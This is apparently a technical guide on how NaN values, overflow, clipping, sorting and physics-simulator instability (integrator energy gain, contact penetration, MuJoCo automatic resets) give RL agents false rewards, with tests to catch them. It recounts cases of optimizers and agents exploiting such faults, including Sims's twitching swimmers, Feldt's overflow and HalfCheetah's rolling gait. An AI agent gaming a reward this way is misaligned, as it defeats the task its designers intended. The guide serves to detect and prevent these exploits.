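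Comparisons inside the reward can be worse, because tests such as > and ≤ are false when either value is NaN, so the program takes the "else" branch. For example, if the code gives a reward of −d when the distance d to the target is greater than 0.05 and a bonus of 10 otherwise, a NaN distance earns the bonus. If the code instead gives the bonus when d is at most 0.05 and −d otherwise, a NaN distance produces a NaN reward, which a later check can catch.

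A reviewer can look for these faults by checking that NaN takes the failure branch at each comparison. An explicit test that every value in the state is finite is clearer, and it also catches infinity, which can pass a one-sided check such as h < 0.3.

### Maximum, minimum and clipping

Python's built-in max keeps the first value and replaces it only if a later one is greater. Belopolsky (2016) pointed out in *Consider adding clip or clamp function to math* that max(nan, 1) is therefore NaN but max(1, nan) is 1. The built-in min depends on argument order in the same way.

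This can decide whether a failed step earns nothing or the full reward. Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues (2020), in *dm_control*, describe a collection of simulated control tasks from DeepMind. One task rewards a two-legged runner called Cheetah for its forward speed v, up to 10 metres per second, with r(v) = max(0, min(v/10, 1)). There are four ways to order the arguments of this formula in plain Python. They agree for every ordinary speed but not for NaN:

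| Python expression | Reward when v is NaN |
|---|---|
| max(0, min(v/10, 1)) | 0 |
| max(min(v/10, 1), 0) | NaN |
| max(0, min(1, v/10)) | 1 |
| max(min(1, v/10), 0) | 1 |

In the last two rows, min returns 1 because the comparison NaN < 1 is false. The runner therefore gets the full-speed reward on every step where its speed is undefined.

The software itself doesn't have this fault, because it computes the reward with a function called tolerance(). Tassa and colleagues describe tolerance() as returning 1 when a value is inside a given interval and 0 when it is outside, with an optional gradual fall between the two. NaN is never inside the interval, so the result is either 0 or NaN, depending on the shape of the gradual fall.

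NumPy, PyTorch and JAX each have two maximum functions. According to NumPy's documentation, maximum returns NaN if either input is NaN, while fmax ignores NaN when the other input is a number. PyTorch's *torch.fmax* describes the same difference between torch.maximum and torch.fmax, and JAX follows NumPy. PyTorch's fmax wraps the standard C++ function, so reward code written directly in C++ is likely to ignore NaN too.

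Clipping limits a number to a range, and many training programs clip rewards as a precaution. NumPy's clip and PyTorch's clamp return NaN for a NaN input, so the invalid reward stays visible. A clip built from fmin and fmax hides it by replacing NaN with one of the limits. With limits of −10 and 10, fmin(fmax(x, −10), 10) turns NaN into −10 and fmax(fmin(x, 10), −10) turns it into 10, although both expressions clip every ordinary number correctly.

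The limits can also be NaN, for example if the program calculates them from faulty running statistics. Gimelshein describes a change to PyTorch's clamp in *make clamp_min/max use minimum/maximum kernels*. Before the change, clamp passed on a NaN from the input but not from the limits, so a faulty limit could go unnoticed. The change didn't yet cover limits given as single numbers. In Triton, a language for writing GPU programs, clamp isn't guaranteed to pass on a NaN input unless the programmer asks for it, and the result is undefined if a limit is NaN. A reviewer therefore has to check which library's clip the code uses, and sometimes which version.

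All of these functions clip +∞ to the upper limit. This removes the reward spike, but the failed step still earns the maximum reward. If the limit is 10 and ordinary steps rarely earn more than 1, the agent still has an incentive to cause the fault.

### Sorting and selection

Some optimizers, including many evolutionary algorithms, only rank their candidates, so how far one score exceeds the others doesn't matter. However, a candidate that ranks first by mistake still helps form the next generation.

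NumPy has placed NaN at the end of a sorted array since version 1.4.0. The default order is ascending, so the highest returns are also at the end. A program that sorts the returns and takes the last k as the best will therefore select failed runs that returned NaN before any others. The table lists several common ways to choose the k best returns from an array r.

| Code | Are NaN returns chosen? |
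|---|---|
| numpy.argsort(r)[-k:] | Yes, before any other |
| numpy.argsort(r)[::-1][:k] | Yes, before any other |
| numpy.argsort(-r)[:k] | Only if there are fewer than k others |
| numpy.sort(r, descending=True)[:k] | Only if there are fewer than k others |
| torch.topk(r, k) | Yes, before any other |

The minus sign in the third row makes the best return the smallest number, so the best candidates come first. NaN still goes to the end because −NaN is also NaN. The descending option in the fourth row is new in NumPy 2.5.0 and keeps NaN at the end in both orders. PyTorch treats NaN as larger than every number, so moving a program between NumPy and PyTorch can change whether failed runs rank first.

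This can quickly take over a search that uses the cross-entropy method. The method draws candidates from a normal distribution, runs each one, and keeps a small group of the best, called the elite. It then sets the distribution's mean and standard deviation to those of the elite and repeats.

Suppose each candidate is a single number θ that sets how hard a motor pushes. The true reward is highest at θ = 1, and the simulator breaks and returns NaN whenever θ is above 3. The search starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Each generation, it draws 100 candidates and keeps an elite of 10, selected with `numpy.argsort(r)[-10:]`.

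1. In the first generation, about 7 of the 100 candidates have θ above 3 and return NaN. All 7 enter the elite, with an average θ of about 3.9, together with the 3 best honest candidates, which are close to 1. The new mean is about 3.0 and the new standard deviation about 1.5.
2. In the second generation, about half of the candidates break the simulator, so the whole elite consists of failed runs. The mean rises to about 4.2 and the standard deviation falls to about 0.9.
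3. In the third generation, about 91 percent of the candidates break the simulator.

With `numpy.argsort(-r)[:10]`, the first elite would be the 10 candidates closest to 1, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.2, and the second generation would almost never reach 3. The two programs differ only in how they sort, and both work correctly as long as nothing returns NaN.

The candidates show no sign of the problem, because the method averages their θ values, which are finite, and never does arithmetic with the scores. Evolution strategies that replace each score with its rank before computing an update also do no arithmetic with the scores. If the ranks come from an ascending sort, the failed run gets the highest rank, which is an ordinary finite number.

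Python's built-in sorted function fails less predictably. MakotoE, in *why does sorted not sort an array that contains nan values*, asked why it left such an array out of order when NumPy could sort it. The function uses "less than" comparisons, which are always false when either value is NaN, so the numbers on either side of a NaN may never change places. For example, sorted([900, nan, 100]) returns the list unchanged. A program that takes the last item as the best would choose the candidate that scored 100 over the one that scored 900.

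Many programs that compare candidates one at a time keep the best score so far and replace it when a new score is greater. If the first candidate's NaN score is stored as the best, that candidate remains the best until the end of the run, because no later score is greater than NaN. This can also happen in code that saves the best version of a policy during training. Starting the best score at negative infinity prevents the problem, because NaN is not greater than negative infinity and so never replaces it.

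In tournament selection, the program draws two candidates and keeps the first if it has the higher score and the second otherwise. A candidate with a NaN score loses whenever it comes first and wins whenever it comes second. If the order is random, it wins half of its contests, even against the best candidate.

### Replacing NaN with a number

Programmers often clean up rewards with `nan_to_num`, a function available in NumPy, PyTorch and JAX. By default, all three versions replace NaN with 0, positive infinity with the largest finite number in the format, and negative infinity with the most negative finite number. Programmers can also choose other replacements.

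Whether 0 is a good or bad reward depends on the task. Suppose the reward consists of penalties for distance and effort and averages about −5 per step. An ordinary 200-step episode then returns about −1,000. If the agent can break the simulator after 10 steps and the code turns every later NaN into 0, the episode returns about −50. A policy that doesn't break the simulator would have to average −0.25 per step or better to match that. Breaking the simulator is therefore likely to be the best policy the agent can find, and the incentive to do it grows with the penalties for ordinary behavior.

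Tasks with a maximum reward of 0 are common. In Gymnasium's Reacher, a simulated arm tries to touch a target, and the reward is minus the distance to the target minus a penalty for effort. The arm gets 0 only when it is exactly on the target and applies no force. If someone applied nan_to_num with its default settings to this reward, a NaN from a broken simulation would become 0, the same score as perfect performance.

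Cleaning each part of a reward separately can cause the same problem in a task with positive rewards. InvertedDoublePendulum gives a reward of 10 per step for keeping the poles up, minus penalties that depend on the tip's position and the speed of the joints. If the state is NaN, the penalties and the total are NaN too. Cleaning the total gives 0, which is a poor score in this task. But cleaning each penalty before subtracting it would set the penalties to 0 and leave the bonus. The agent would then get 10 on every step, more than it can normally earn, and the task's termination check would never end the episode.

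The default replacement for infinity, the largest finite number in the format, is rarely useful. Suppose one return in a batch of 100 is the largest binary64 number and the program rescales the batch by its standard deviation. Squaring that return's difference from the mean overflows, so the standard deviation becomes infinite, and dividing by it turns every advantage into 0. The batch then contributes nothing to learning, and no NaN appears. Two such returns add up to infinity. In binary32, the replacement becomes infinity again if later code converts it to either of the 16-bit formats.

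Zero rewards in a log can come from a fault in training rather than from an agent exploiting the replacement. In *Policy returning NaN weights and NaN biases*, a thread on the forum of the machine learning framework Ray, a user described training a robot whose joint positions became NaN within 200 training iterations. Every environment then returned a reward of 0.0. Large repeated actions could break the physics engine, and the user first suspected that the policy was choosing them. But a check at the start of each step showed that the actions were already NaN when they reached the simulator. The user traced them to NaN gradients, which had corrupted the network's weights.

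The same thread shows how averages can hide the fault. The training program printed the warning "Mean of empty slice" from nanmean, a function that leaves out NaN values before averaging. The function warns only when no values remain. If 99 of 100 values are NaN, it returns the remaining value without a warning. A log that uses nanmean needs a separate count of the values left out.

### What a failed step should be worth

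However a program handles a failed step, it gives that step a value. Tassa and colleagues write that learning agents "are very good at discovering and exploiting instabilities", so it is safest to assume that the agent will learn what value a failure receives. The table continues the example of a task with a reward of −5 per step for 200 steps. The lowest possible reward for a valid step is −20, and the agent breaks the simulator after 10 steps.

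| What the program does | Return |
|---|---|
| No failure, ordinary play | −1,000 |
| Pays 0 for each remaining step | −50 |
| Ends the episode and pays 0 | −50 |
| Ends the episode and pays −20 once | −70 |
| Pays −20 for each remaining step | −3,850 |
| Ends the episode and pays −3,800 at once | −3,850 |

In this task, ending the episode spares the agent all later penalties, so receiving the worst legal reward once doesn't deter it from failing. To make sure that a failure never scores better than a valid continuation, the program has to give the agent the worst legal reward for every remaining step. With discounting and no fixed time limit, this total is the worst reward divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. If the worst reward is −20 and γ is 0.99, the total is −2,000.

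In a task where every reward is positive, ending the episode is enough, because the agent loses everything it would have earned later. Shifting the rewards so that none is negative is therefore an alternative to a large penalty, provided that all ordinary episodes have the same length. (If the agent can end an episode early by succeeding, a positive reward per step may teach it to put off success.)

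dm_control combines these choices. By default, it raises an error when MuJoCo reports an invalid state, and the run stops unless other code catches the error. Tasks built with its Composer framework can turn this off. The program then logs a warning, gives the failed step a reward of 0 and ends the episode with a discount of 0, which tells the learner to expect no further reward. Rewards in dm_control are between 0 and 1, so 0 is the worst legal reward and breaking the simulator can't beat valid play. That protection disappears if someone writes a Composer task with negative rewards and leaves the rest unchanged. The collection's own exception to the 0-to-1 rule is LQR, a task with moving masses whose reward has no limit, so there is no worst legal reward to charge. A designer of such a task has to choose a floor.

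The discount distinguishes between kinds of episode ending. When an episode stops at a time limit, dm_control keeps the discount at 1, and the learner may estimate the reward the agent would have received afterwards. If the program treats a failed step like a time limit, the learner will use its network to estimate the value of a NaN state and get NaN.

Learners that estimate state values typically compute r + γV(s′), the reward plus the discounted value of the next state s′, and set the discount γ to 0 when the episode ends. If s′ contains NaN, V(s′) does too, and the result is still NaN because 0 × NaN is NaN. The program should replace the state with a finite one, such as the last valid state, before it stores the step. Multiplying a NaN reward by 0 doesn't remove the NaN either, so the code has to select a different value instead.

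mjlab, a framework that trains robots in parallel MuJoCo simulations, includes a termination check for NaN called nan_detection. It ends only the affected simulations, resets them and lets the others continue. mjlab's *NaN Guard* describes this as "a band-aid, not a cure". If NaN appears at the point where the robot does what the task requires, such as grasping an object, the episode ends before the robot gets its reward and the policy never learns to grasp. The documentation recommends first finding out why the NaN occurs, for which mjlab has a separate tool, and using the termination check to keep training stable in the meantime.

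A penalty can make this problem worse. Suppose a successful grasp earns 100 and one attempt in five breaks the simulator. If a failure earns nothing, an attempt is worth 80 on average and the agent can still learn to grasp. If a failure earns −500, an attempt is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 = −20 on average, and the agent learns to avoid the object. So the penalty that stops an agent from breaking the simulator on purpose can also stop it from doing the task. When the failures happen at the goal, no choice of penalty avoids this, and the only real remedy is to repair the physics.

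mjlab logs how often the check ends an episode, and its documentation advises users to watch that number. It is most informative next to the average return. If both rise together, the agent may be profiting from failures. If failures fall while the success rate stays near zero, it may have learned to avoid the states that the task requires.

Discarding the whole episode keeps the bad data from the learner, but the program then maximises the average return of only the episodes that survive. Suppose a safe policy always returns 1,000, while a risky one returns 1,200 in 40 percent of episodes and breaks the simulator in the rest. After the program discards the failures, the risky policy averages 1,200 and looks better by 200. If each failed episode counted as 0, it would average 480.

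An agent could also use failures to remove bad results from its average, if failed episodes are discarded. Suppose half of the episodes start in an easy position and return −200, while the other half start in a hard one and return −1,000. The average over all episodes is −600. If a policy breaks the simulator after every hard start, only the easy episodes remain and the average is −200. A policy-gradient method can learn to do this without training on any discarded episode. It makes the actions in below-average episodes less likely, and the hard episodes that finish are below average. Probability therefore shifts from their actions to others, including those that cause a failure.

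In RLlib, the reinforcement learning library in Ray, an environment can raise StepFailedRecreateEnvError when a step fails, for instance because an external simulator has crashed. The program that collects the data catches the error and resets the environment. The documentation warns that this can lead to an endless loop of resets. It also presents the error as a way to keep regular crashes out of the log, which makes it harder to see how common they are. Code that discards episodes should count them and stop if their share rises above a small limit.

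Stopping the whole run at the first failed step keeps the agent from learning anything from the fault and ensures that someone looks at it. This is the best choice while a task is new, but it becomes impractical at scale if the fault is rare and hard to remove. With 4,096 parallel simulations, a fault that occurs once in 100 million steps would stop the run after about 24,000 steps per simulation.

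For long runs, a workable order is to test the raw state and reward for non-finite values before any clipping, cleaning or averaging. If either fails, the program marks the step as failed and counts it, substitutes a finite state, assigns the reward chosen for failures and ends the episode with a discount of 0. The program should give positive infinity the same reward as NaN instead of replacing it with the largest finite number.

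A reviewer can check all of this with a test that puts NaN into the state of one simulation halfway through an episode, runs the real training code up to the point where the learner receives the data, and compares the return with that of a valid episode. The reviewer should then repeat the test with positive infinity, and with a NaN that appears only in the reward. If the optimizer selects candidates by rank, the test should include the selection step and confirm that the broken candidate is not in the elite.

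## Checking the physics simulator for instability, overflow and resets

A physics simulator can cause a false reward without producing a NaN. It moves bodies forward in small time steps, and the error in each step can add energy that no motor supplied. That energy then increases a reward for speed, height or distance. If the energy keeps growing, the numbers eventually overflow. Some simulators then silently reset the robot to its starting position, and a reward formula can count that change in position as movement.

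### How a time step creates energy

The simplest way to advance a simulation is explicit Euler. It takes the position x and velocity v at the start of a step, and assumes that the velocity and the forces stay the same for the whole step of length h. Consider a mass on a frictionless spring, which pulls it back toward zero with an acceleration of −ω²x. The constant ω measures how fast the mass oscillates, in radians per second. One step is then:

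- new x = x + hv
- new v = v − hω²x

The energy per unit of mass is E = ½(v² + ω²x²). With the new values it becomes ½[(v − hω²x)² + ω²(x + hv)²]. Multiplying out the squares gives the terms −2hω²xv and +2hω²xv, which cancel and leave (1 + (ωh)²) × ½(v² + ω²x²). So every step multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωh)², although a real spring of this kind would keep it constant.

If ω is 100 per second and h is 0.01 seconds, the energy doubles at each step. An initial energy of 1 overflows binary32 after 128 steps, or 1.28 seconds of simulated time, and binary64 after 1,024 steps. When the energy overflows in binary32, the velocity is only about 10¹⁹, so checking the velocity for infinity would miss the fault, even though a reward or penalty that squares the velocity would already be infinite.

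When ωh is small, the energy grows by a factor of about e^(ω²ht) over a time t. A slow spring with ω = 1 gains only 1 percent per second at a step of 0.01 seconds, which is likely to go unnoticed. A spring with ω = 100 gains a factor of about 21,000 in one second, even with a step ten times shorter. A simulator can therefore look accurate in ordinary motion and still add energy to fast vibrations.

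Karl Sims ran into this problem in the 1990s when he evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. According to Lehman and colleagues, his simulator first used a simple Euler method, which worked well for typical motion. But some of the creatures he was evolving to swim learned to twitch small body parts quickly, and the resulting integration errors gave them free energy that moved them through the water at unrealistic speeds. After Sims patched the simulator, the creatures evolved other ways of moving that didn't violate the laws of physics. This is a first-hand account, since Sims co-authored the collection, but it gives no speeds or step sizes.

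Semi-implicit Euler instead updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to update the position. The table shows the energy over time of a spring that starts at rest with an energy of 1.

| Step | Explicit, ωh = 1 | Semi-implicit, ωh = 1 | Semi-implicit, ωh = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 78 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 298 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 1,073 |
| 5 | 32 | 2 | 3,806 |
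| 6 | 64 | 1 | 13,439 |

With semi-implicit integration, the energy oscillates but doesn't grow over time at ωh = 1. At ωh = 2.1, it grows by a factor of about 3.5 per step and overflows binary32 in about 70 steps.

A semi-implicit simulation of an undamped spring stays stable while ωh is below 2, where ω is the spring's natural frequency in radians per second and h is the time step in seconds. Each step multiplies the position and velocity (x, v) by a fixed 2 × 2 matrix, whose two growth factors (its eigenvalues) have a product of 1 and a sum of 2 − (ωh)². While the sum is between −2 and 2, both factors have a size of 1, so the motion stays bounded. Once ωh exceeds 2, one factor is larger than 1 in size and the motion grows exponentially. With ω = 100, the step must be shorter than 0.02 seconds. In a robot, the stiffest spring attached to the lightest part usually sets the limit, so making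 a part lighter or a joint stiffer can make the simulation unstable even if the time step stays the same.

MuJoCo's *XML Reference* lists semi-implicit Euler as the default integrator. MuJoCo also treats joint damping implicitly, calculating it from the velocity at the end of the step, but by default it doesn't do this for the viscosity of a surrounding fluid. For a simulation that only needs some damping, the documentation recommends joint damping or one of two other integrators, implicit and implicitfast.

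Damping should only remove energy, but an explicit method can make it add energy. Suppose water resistance changes a light fin's velocity by −0.1 × v × |v| in each step. At 10 metres per second the fin stops in one step. At 30 it ends the step at −60, then goes to 300 and then to −8,700. Any speed above 20 grows in this way, and any speed below 20 shrinks. A test at ordinary speeds would find nothing wrong, but an optimizer that tries fast twitches would soon find the threshold. (Lehman and colleagues don't say which force produced the errors in Sims's simulator, so drag is only one candidate.)

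### Contact and penetration

Many simulators check for collisions only at the end of each step. By then a foot may already be below the ground, and the simulator often pushes it out with a virtual spring and damper whose force grows with the depth of the overlap. The foot got there without compressing the spring, so the spring's energy is added to the system rather than taken from the foot's motion.

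In the worst case, a foot of mass m and speed v is just above the ground at one step and a distance vh below it at the next. A contact spring of stiffness k then holds ½k(vh)² of energy. Because ω² = k/m, this equals (ωh)² times the foot's kinetic energy. Explicit Euler adds the same fraction to a spring's energy at each step. For example, a 1-kilogram foot moving at 2 metres per second has 2 joules of kinetic energy. With a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre and a step of 0.01 seconds, the foot sinks 2 centimetres and the spring holds another 2 joules. Without damping, the foot could leave the ground at 2.8 metres per second. A step of 0.001 seconds would add only 0.02 joules.

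An optimizer found this source of energy when Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved the shapes of soft robots made of cells. To save computation, their simulator estimated how long a time step it could use while remaining stable. It gave robots with fewer cells a longer step because it rated them as more stable. Lehman and colleagues report that evolution reduced the robots to only a few cells. The longer step let the bottom cells sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision, and the corrective force pushed them up again. The robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

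The researchers increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum size of a robot and changed how the simulator calculated the time step. The general fault was that the optimizer could influence the accuracy of its own evaluation. A reviewer should look for anything the agent controls that also sets the time step, the number of solver iterations or the level of detail in collision detection. If a simulator must adapt its step, it can base the step on an estimate of the actual error in that step, with a fixed upper limit.

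Contact code can also fail when the geometry is unusual. Some of the creatures Sims evolved for jumping touched the corners of two of their own body parts together in a way that triggered an error in the collision response and threw them into the air. Shortening the time step may not fix such a fault, because the collision formula itself could be the cause.

MuJoCo has a safeguard against contacts that are too stiff for the time step. A setting called solref determines how quickly the virtual spring and damper correct an overlap, and a smaller first value makes the contact stiffer. With the refsafe flag on, which is the default, the solver raises any first value below twice the time step to that limit. At a step of 0.005 seconds, a value of 0.004 becomes 0.01. A reviewer should check that nobody has turned the flag off to get stiffer contacts.

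### Overflow in the simulator

Robert Feldt used evolution in 1997 to design software for braking aircraft that land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums. Feldt (1998) describes eighty programs evolved this way and tested on 10,000 cases. *Forcing Software Diversity by Making Diverse Design Decisions* (Feldt, 1998) describes a further study with 435 versions of a braking controller. In both studies, Feldt investigated whether separately evolved programs fail in different situations.

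The problem seemed hard, but evolution almost immediately produced nearly perfect solutions, even for heavy bombers. According to Lehman and colleagues, the programs created a force so large that the calculation overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded the force as zero. Since lower stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot improved the score, zero force received a perfect score. Feldt suspected the simulator only after he had looked for a bug in the evolutionary algorithm and found none.

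By default, an IEEE floating-point number that is too large to store becomes infinity, rather than rolling over to zero as in Lehman and colleagues' explanation of the zero force. An infinite force would have received the worst possible score, so something else must have produced the zero. Lehman and colleagues don't identify the variable or its format in the anecdote. One possibility is a conversion to integers. On x86 processors, converting a floating-point number that is too large for a 32-bit integer gives −2³¹, whose lowest 16 bits are all zero. A program that then stored the result as a 16-bit integer would record a force of exactly 0. Another possibility is division by an overflowed number, since 1/∞ is 0.

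In either case, a reviewer would check the same code, namely conversions to integers and divisions whose denominator can overflow. Rewards that penalise force, energy or error are especially vulnerable because their best value is zero.

A calculation independent of the force code would have exposed the fault. Suppose an aircraft of 10,000 kilograms lands at 60 metres per second and stops within 100 metres. It loses 18 million joules of kinetic energy, so the average force on it must be at least 180,000 newtons. If the simulator shows the aircraft stopping in that distance with almost no force, its outputs are inconsistent.

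A more recent case involves both very high scores and an overflow, which are easy to conflate. In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) automatically tuned the settings of PETS, a learning algorithm that trains neural networks to predict what a simulated robot will do, then uses the cross-entropy method to plan actions with those predictions. One test task was HalfCheetah, in which a two-legged MuJoCo robot must run forward as fast as it can. Each training run had 300 trials of 1,000 steps.

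The most successful tuning method on this task, population-based training, trains many agents in parallel. At regular intervals it replaces the worst agents with copies of the best and slightly changes the copied settings. The five best agents reached an average return of about 50,000, and automatic tuning as a whole outperformed settings chosen by human experts about tenfold. The agents had discovered a rolling gait, in which the robot cartwheels continually and moves far faster than it can by running. In some runs, the robot moved so fast that the simulator stopped with an overflow error.

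The high scores came from the rolling gait. Zhang and colleagues don't show that the overflow produced any reward, and agents that hit the error stopped training. Their explanations of the error differ. They attribute it to the robot's speed in the main text, but mention a bug in MuJoCo in one figure caption and, in another, a bug in the HalfCheetah environment that lets the forward speed go to infinity.

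A variant of the tuning method provides some evidence that the gait was responsible. The variant returned agents to an earlier checkpoint when their performance dropped. Agents have to fall over before they can learn to roll, so the variant kept undoing that first step. When it tuned the planner's settings, most agents ended near 10,000 with a fast running gait.

It is less clear whether the rolling gait was physically sound. The reward in HalfCheetah is mostly the forward speed in metres per second, so a total of 50,000 over 1,000 steps is an average of about 50 metres per second, or 180 kilometres per hour. At that speed, with the task's usual simulation step of 0.01 seconds, the robot travels half a metre between collision checks. Contact errors could have produced some of the speed. An energy audit of a saved rolling policy, or a replay with a shorter time step, would test this directly.

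### MuJoCo's automatic reset

MuJoCo has a defence against states that have gone wrong, but the defence can itself affect the reward. MuJoCo's *Simulation*, a chapter of the documentation, prints the code of mj_step, the function that advances the simulation. Leaving out details, it does the following:

1. Check the positions, then the velocities.
2. Calculate the forces and accelerations.
3. Check the accelerations.
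4. Use the accelerations to update the velocities and positions.

If a check finds a value that is invalid or too large, MuJoCo resets the simulation and the program continues. The reset returns the joints to the model's reference configuration and zeroes the other state variables, including velocities, simulated time and control signals. MuJoCo's *Globals* gives the threshold as 10¹⁰ for positions, velocities and accelerations, and the smallest denominator the engine normally allows as 10⁻¹⁵. MuJoCo silently replaces smaller denominators with that value, which prevents division by zero but still permits very large quotients.

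A limit of 10¹⁰ prevents overflow but is much too high to keep the physics plausible. As a velocity in metres per second, it is about 33 times the speed of light. The simulator also doesn't check new positions and velocities until the next call. Suppose a robot at rest gets an acceleration just under 10¹⁰ metres per second squared, with a time step of 0.01 seconds. This passes every check, but by the end of the step the robot is moving at almost 10⁸ metres per second and has travelled almost 1,000 kilometres. A reward that divides this distance by 0.05 seconds would be almost 20 million.

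The reset can also produce a spike. HalfCheetah calculates the robot's forward speed as (x after − x before)/0.05, where x is the position in metres and 0.05 seconds is the time between the agent's decisions. Suppose the robot is at x = −20 when MuJoCo detects an instability and resets it, and the surrounding code doesn't check for the reset. The position jumps to 0, and the formula gives (0 − (−20))/0.05 = +400. At an ordinary running speed of 10 metres per second, the agent would need 40 steps to earn that much reward.

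Whether the agent gains reward over a whole episode depends on how it got to −20. Rewards are based on changes in position, so they add up over an episode to the final position minus the initial one, divided by 0.05. An agent that starts at 0 and backs up to −20 loses 400 in reward on the way, and only regains that 400 at the reset. The table shows hypothetical sequences, without discounting or penalties for effort.

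| What happens | Rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The robot backs up from 0 to −20, then a reset | −400, then +400 | 0 |
| The robot runs from 0 to 20, then a reset | +400, then −400 | 0 |
| The episode starts at −20, then a reset | +400 | 400 |
| The robot backs up to −20 while the code clips negative rewards to 0, then a reset | 0, then +400 | 400 |
| An instability throws the robot from 0 to 1,000, then a reset | +20,000, then −20,000 | 0 |
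| The same throw on the last step of the episode | +20,000 | 20,000 |

The last row is the most dangerous because the episode ends before the reset can cancel the reward. An agent could learn to trigger the fault at the end of an episode, or at any time in a task such as Hopper, which ends when the robot leaves its healthy range. Even when the reset does cancel the reward, discounting leaves a net gain. With a discount factor of 0.99, a gain of 20,000 followed one step later by a loss of 20,000 is worth 200.

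A reset can teach the agent the wrong behavior even when the total reward is zero. A robot at x = −20 has already taken its earlier losses, and breaking the simulator gains it 400 immediately. An agent that reaches this position by chance during exploration can therefore learn to break the simulator there. A robot that runs well loses 400 if a reset occurs at x = 20, so it may learn to slow down to avoid the reset.

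The simplest way to detect a reset is to check the simulated time, which a reset puts back to zero. Otherwise, the time should advance by the length of the decision interval, apart from rounding. Many environments run several simulation steps per decision, so the program should compare the time after the last step with the expected value. A reset also sets the control signals to zero, so if the environment sets them only once per decision, the motors are off for the rest of the interval.

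MuJoCo also counts its warnings by type and prints a warning the first time its type occurs. A reset clears the counters, so a program that reads them only at the end of an episode can miss earlier faults. The program should read them after every decision and keep its own total.

MuJoCo's documentation lists an `autoreset` flag that can disable the automatic reset, leaving the invalid state in place for other code to detect. This helps only if the environment checks the state after every step and treats an invalid state as a failure. Without that check, disabling the reset avoids the jump in position but may produce a NaN in the reward.

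A reviewer can't assume that other simulators do the same. MJX and MuJoCo Warp are separate versions of MuJoCo for GPUs and similar hardware, and Isaac Lab normally uses a different engine, NVIDIA's PhysX. mjlab runs on MuJoCo Warp, and its termination check for NaN suggests that invalid states can reach its training code.

A short experiment shows how any simulator handles NaN and extreme values. The reviewer writes NaN into one robot's position, advances the simulation by one step and reads the position, velocity and time. If the position is back at its reference value, the simulator resets. If it is still NaN, the environment has to catch it. The reviewer should repeat the experiment with a position of 10¹¹ and a velocity of 10¹¹, and check that the neighbouring simulations in the batch haven't changed.

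GPU simulators usually calculate in binary32, which causes another fault when a robot travels far from the origin. At x = 1,000,000 metres, adjacent binary32 values are 0.0625 metres apart, so a speed calculated as a change in position divided by 0.05 seconds can only be a multiple of 1.25 metres per second. Reading the velocity directly from the simulator avoids this and also keeps the jump in position out of the reward.

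### Tests to run before training

#### Energy audit

An energy audit compares the energy a robot gains with the work its motors do. MuJoCo calculates potential and kinetic energy when its energy flag is on, and according to its documentation, rising energy generally accompanies instability. In the easiest version, the reviewer switches off the motors, contacts, joint limits, friction and damping, and lets the robot swing freely. Its total energy should then stay constant. Some fluctuation is normal with the semi-implicit Euler integrator, so the reviewer should look for a trend. The documentation recommends the Runge-Kutta integrator for such systems because it conserves energy much better.

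That version can't detect faults in the contacts, so the reviewer should repeat the audit with everything switched on. At each simulation step, the program multiplies each motor's torque by its joint's speed and by h, adds the results to get the motors' work, and subtracts that from the change in energy. Friction, damping and collisions should only remove energy, so the difference over an episode should be negative or close to zero, unless the task has wind or moving platforms. A single step can show a gain because soft contacts briefly store energy that MuJoCo's figures leave out.

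In HalfCheetah, for example, the robot weighs about 14 kilograms, so at 50 metres per second it has about 17,500 joules of kinetic energy. If the motors had done only 9,000 joules of work since the robot was at rest, simulation errors would have added at least 8,500 joules.

#### Halved time step

The reviewer can also replay a trained policy with half the simulation step and twice as many steps per decision, so that the agent still acts every 0.05 seconds. The return should change little if it comes from sound physics, but will usually fall sharply if it comes from integration errors. In the explicit Euler example with ω = 100 and h = 0.001, the energy grows by a factor of about 21,000 in one second. With h = 0.0005 it grows by a factor of about 150, which is also wrong but different enough to reveal the error.

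Small differences grow quickly in many physical systems, so two correct simulations of the same robot with different time steps can soon follow different paths. The reviewer should therefore compare average returns over many episodes. Halving the step can also change the contacts in MuJoCo. If a contact's first solref value is 0.006, the refsafe rule raises it to 0.008 at a step of 0.004 seconds but leaves it alone at 0.002, so the contact is stiffer at the shorter step. Setting the value to at least twice the longer step keeps the two simulations comparable.

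A shorter timestep won't reveal every contact error, because MuJoCo finds contact forces by repeated approximation and may stop before the answer is accurate. Its fwdinv flag compares these forces with those from an exact formula, and a large difference means the solver hasn't converged. This check is useful when someone has reduced the number of iterations to speed up training, which MuJoCo's documentation says MJX users sometimes do.

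#### Extreme actions

Random actions rarely hold every motor at its limit or reverse all of them at once, so the reviewer should test such patterns deliberately. Useful patterns are full force in each direction and reversals at every decision and at several lower frequencies, which imitate the twitching of Sims's swimmers. The starting positions should include a robot on its back, joints at their limits and body parts pressed together. For each run, the program records the highest speed and acceleration, the largest unexplained gain in energy and the number of resets. The reviewer should also send actions far outside the permitted range and confirm that they have the same effect as actions at the limit. MuJoCo normally clamps control signals for motors that have a range, but a flag can turn this off.

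A short optimization run strengthens the test if it maximizes the unexplained gain in energy or the robot's highest speed instead of the task reward. Optimizers are good at finding faults, and this run can reveal them before training depends on the simulator. Feldt drew a similar conclusion from the braking experiment, and Lehman and colleagues report that his ideas about using evolution to test software became important early work in that field.

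#### Speed limits

The last precaution is a speed limit that is checked during training. The designer works out the highest speed the robot could plausibly reach and treats any step above it as failed. For a small runner the limit might be 20 metres per second, or 1 metre in 0.05 seconds. A test for larger jumps would catch the reset from −20 to 0 and the throw to 1,000 metres. It would also have stopped the HalfCheetah agents from rolling at 50 metres per second, so the designer has to decide whether such a gait is acceptable. Saving the state just before the first failure makes the fault much easier to reproduce.

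The limit can't replace the check on simulated time, because a reset from −0.4 to 0 moves the robot by less than 1 metre and still produces a reward of +8.

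## Checking rewards built on measured times, tolerances and normalization

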